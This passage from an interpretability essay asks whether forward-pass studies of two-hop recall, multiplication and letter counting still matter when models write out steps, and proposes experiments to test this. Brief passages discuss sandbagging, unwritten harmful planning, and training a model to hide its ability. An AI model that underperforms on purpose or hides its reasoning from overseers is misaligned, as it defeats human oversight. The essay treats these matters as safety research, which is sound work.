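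Even if the argument is mostly right about written solutions, studies of a single forward pass could still be useful. They might predict when a model needs to write out steps, explain errors within a written step, suggest better training, or show what a model can work out without writing.

### Predicting when a model needs to write

If a model hops too late, finding the bridge entity only after the layers that hold the second fact, it should have to write the entity down. The evidence for this is thin so far, because Biran and colleagues found no consistent delay on failed questions. The type of bridge entity predicts success far better, since GPT-4o usually succeeded when the entity was a country and rarely when it was a year.

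Simple facts about the problem also predict errors well on the other tasks. The number of repeated letters in a word predicts counting errors without any knowledge of the network. For multiplication, the number of products and carries in each column suggests that the middle digits will be hardest. Bai and colleagues' analysis explains why training gets stuck on those digits, but doesn't identify which multiplications a large model could answer in a single forward pass.

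The most direct test is to ask the model for an immediate answer and check it. A prediction from a circuit would be useful mainly where that test is misleading, for instance when an unfamiliar prompt confuses the model. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than it can. Google DeepMind thinks methods based on internals may detect this well, but none of the studies of the three tasks has tried to detect sandbagging this way.

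### Explaining errors inside a written step

The best evidence on this question comes from multiplication, though it relies on studies of short sums. When Qwen3-8B added its partial products wrongly, it failed at a sum it had not broken into smaller steps. Nikankin and colleagues' account of simple arithmetic as a collection of rough rules could apply to such mistakes. But nobody has shown that the neurons behind those rules cause errors in the middle of a long written solution, where earlier text can also mislead the model.

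When a model counts letters by writing out the word, it can misspell it. Probes that read the letters in individual tokens are relevant to this error, because the model has to recall each token's spelling to write it. The claim that late layers suppress the total is not relevant, because a written tally replaces that total. A model can also count over the wrong text, such as the whole reasoning trace instead of the word. Research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length is closer to this problem, because that model must count from the last line break and ignore everything before it.

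Studies of two-hop failures are the least informative about errors in written steps, because of how researchers choose the questions. Liu and colleagues found 1,029 two-hop questions for which Llama 3 8B got both single facts right. It failed 420 of them, and they analysed these failures most closely. Writing down the bridge entity should fix many of those. For another 301 questions, the model got the two-hop answer wrong and also failed on at least one of the single facts. Written steps are much less likely to help there, so users would still see those errors. Liu and colleagues discuss them only briefly, and trace them to weak recall of the early facts.

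### Suggesting better training

Bai and colleagues' auxiliary loss for multiplication is the strongest example of a repair that came from understanding a network. Its success also meets a standard Nanda's team sets for claims of understanding, because it confirms a prediction that anyone can check without interpretability concepts.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the repair is specific to multiplication. They expect that more general repairs exist but did not test any. Qiu and colleagues succeeded another way, without supplying any running values.

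Ordinary fine-tuning was the repair that worked for letter counting. Datta and colleagues did not test a repair of their own, which they name as a limitation. Two-hop recall is the clearest disappointment, because Balesni and colleagues tried two repairs based on the suspected mechanism and neither helped with new questions.

A successful repair would also reduce how much a model has to write. Users would get quicker answers, but the model would be harder to oversee by reading its reasoning. Safety researchers who study these failures should want to know how such a repair could be made, mainly so that they can anticipate it.

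### Showing what a model can compute unwritten

For safety, a deployed model's capabilities matter more than its usual behaviour. A model that can plan something harmful without writing it down is a concern even if it usually writes down its plans. Accuracy tests show that a model can solve a problem without writing out steps, but they often don't show whether it combined facts, recalled the answer or guessed.

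Two-hop recall is the best example of this use. Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California and showed that the model used an unwritten intermediate fact, which a correct answer alone could not have shown. Liu and colleagues' work gives a reason for caution, because if the answer can become readable before the bridge entity, the order in which a tool detects them is poor evidence of how the model reasoned.

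The evidence from multiplication is more limited. Bai and colleagues found the running values in a small network, which leaves open whether large models with nearly perfect scores on 4-digit products compute the same values. For letter counting, nobody has shown that the models use the count information that probes detect.

### A verdict for each task

The argument that forward-pass studies have lost their subject largely holds for studies of letter counting. These studies use small models, and a little direct training reduces the failure. Their main claim, that models represent the correct count internally but suppress it, has not held up well enough in control experiments to guide work on larger models. Research on how tokens encode their spelling remains useful because a model needs that information even when it spells the word out.

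The work on multiplication in two-layer networks explains little about what chatbots do, since chatbots either write out the partial products or multiply in some way that nobody has examined. It is still valuable as research on training, even if larger models write out their steps. It showed that a network can have enough layers for a task and still not learn it, and it identified what was missing.

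The argument is weakest against research on two-hop recall. An overseer needs to know about a model's ability to combine facts without writing them down, and models are getting better at this. But most existing work examines why weak models fail, on questions that may allow shortcuts. Critics are right that more studies of GPT-J would add little. Applying the same methods to a strong open-weight model that succeeds would be much more informative.

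### Experiments that could refute the claimed uses

To test whether a circuit can predict the need to write, researchers could take an open-weight model with a reasoning setting that they can turn off, and a set of two-hop questions without shortcuts. On some of the questions, they would use patching to find the layer where the bridge entity becomes usable and the last layer where the second lookup can still begin. The difference gives a margin:

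margin = last layer for the second lookup − layer where the bridge entity becomes usable

In the earlier Tesla example, the age appears at layer 28 and the element lookup ends at layer 15, so the margin is −13 and the model should need to write "86". If the age appeared at layer 9, the margin would be 6 and the model could answer without writing it.

The researchers would make their predictions for new questions before turning reasoning on. Whenever a sentence in the model's reasoning named the bridge entity, they would resample it until it didn't, then check whether the answer was still correct. They would have to do the same for indirect references, such as "one more than 85". They would also test a simpler predictor, based on the kind of bridge entity and how well known the facts are, on the same questions. If adding the margin didn't improve its predictions, the circuit would have failed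 as a predictor. In a harder version, they would train a model to hide its ability when asked for immediate answers, then check whether the margin still revealed which questions it could answer unaided.

Errors within steps allow a simple first test. Researchers could collect the sums that a model gets wrong in long written multiplications and give the model each sum separately. If it then nearly always gets them right, the cause lies in the surrounding text, and a circuit for isolated sums cannot explain the errors by itself. If it gets the same sums wrong in both settings, researchers could disable the neurons that matter for an isolated sum and check whether the predicted lines of the written solution go wrong. For letter counting, a probe of each token's spelling should predict which words the model misspells when it writes them out.

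A repair based on studying a mechanism should work better than ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation. Letter counting is a clear test case, because practice on counting "m" did not help GPT-4o count "a". If a counting mechanism is at fault, a repair that targets it while training on a few letters should also improve counting of the other letters. If only the practised letters improve, the account of the mechanism has added nothing beyond fine-tuning.

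A test for unwritten computation could again use invented people to rule out shortcuts. Researchers could teach a strong open-weight model that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, rely on pretraining for the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala, and ask who created the person's favourite language. When the model answers correctly without writing out steps, they would replace its internal representation of Scala with that of Python, which Guido van Rossum created. The answer should change to van Rossum. Replacing Scala with an unrelated entity, such as a city, should not produce that name. If replacements like Python for Scala left the answers to many such questions unchanged, even when researchers patched several layers and positions together, the tools would have failed to find the computation that the model must have done.
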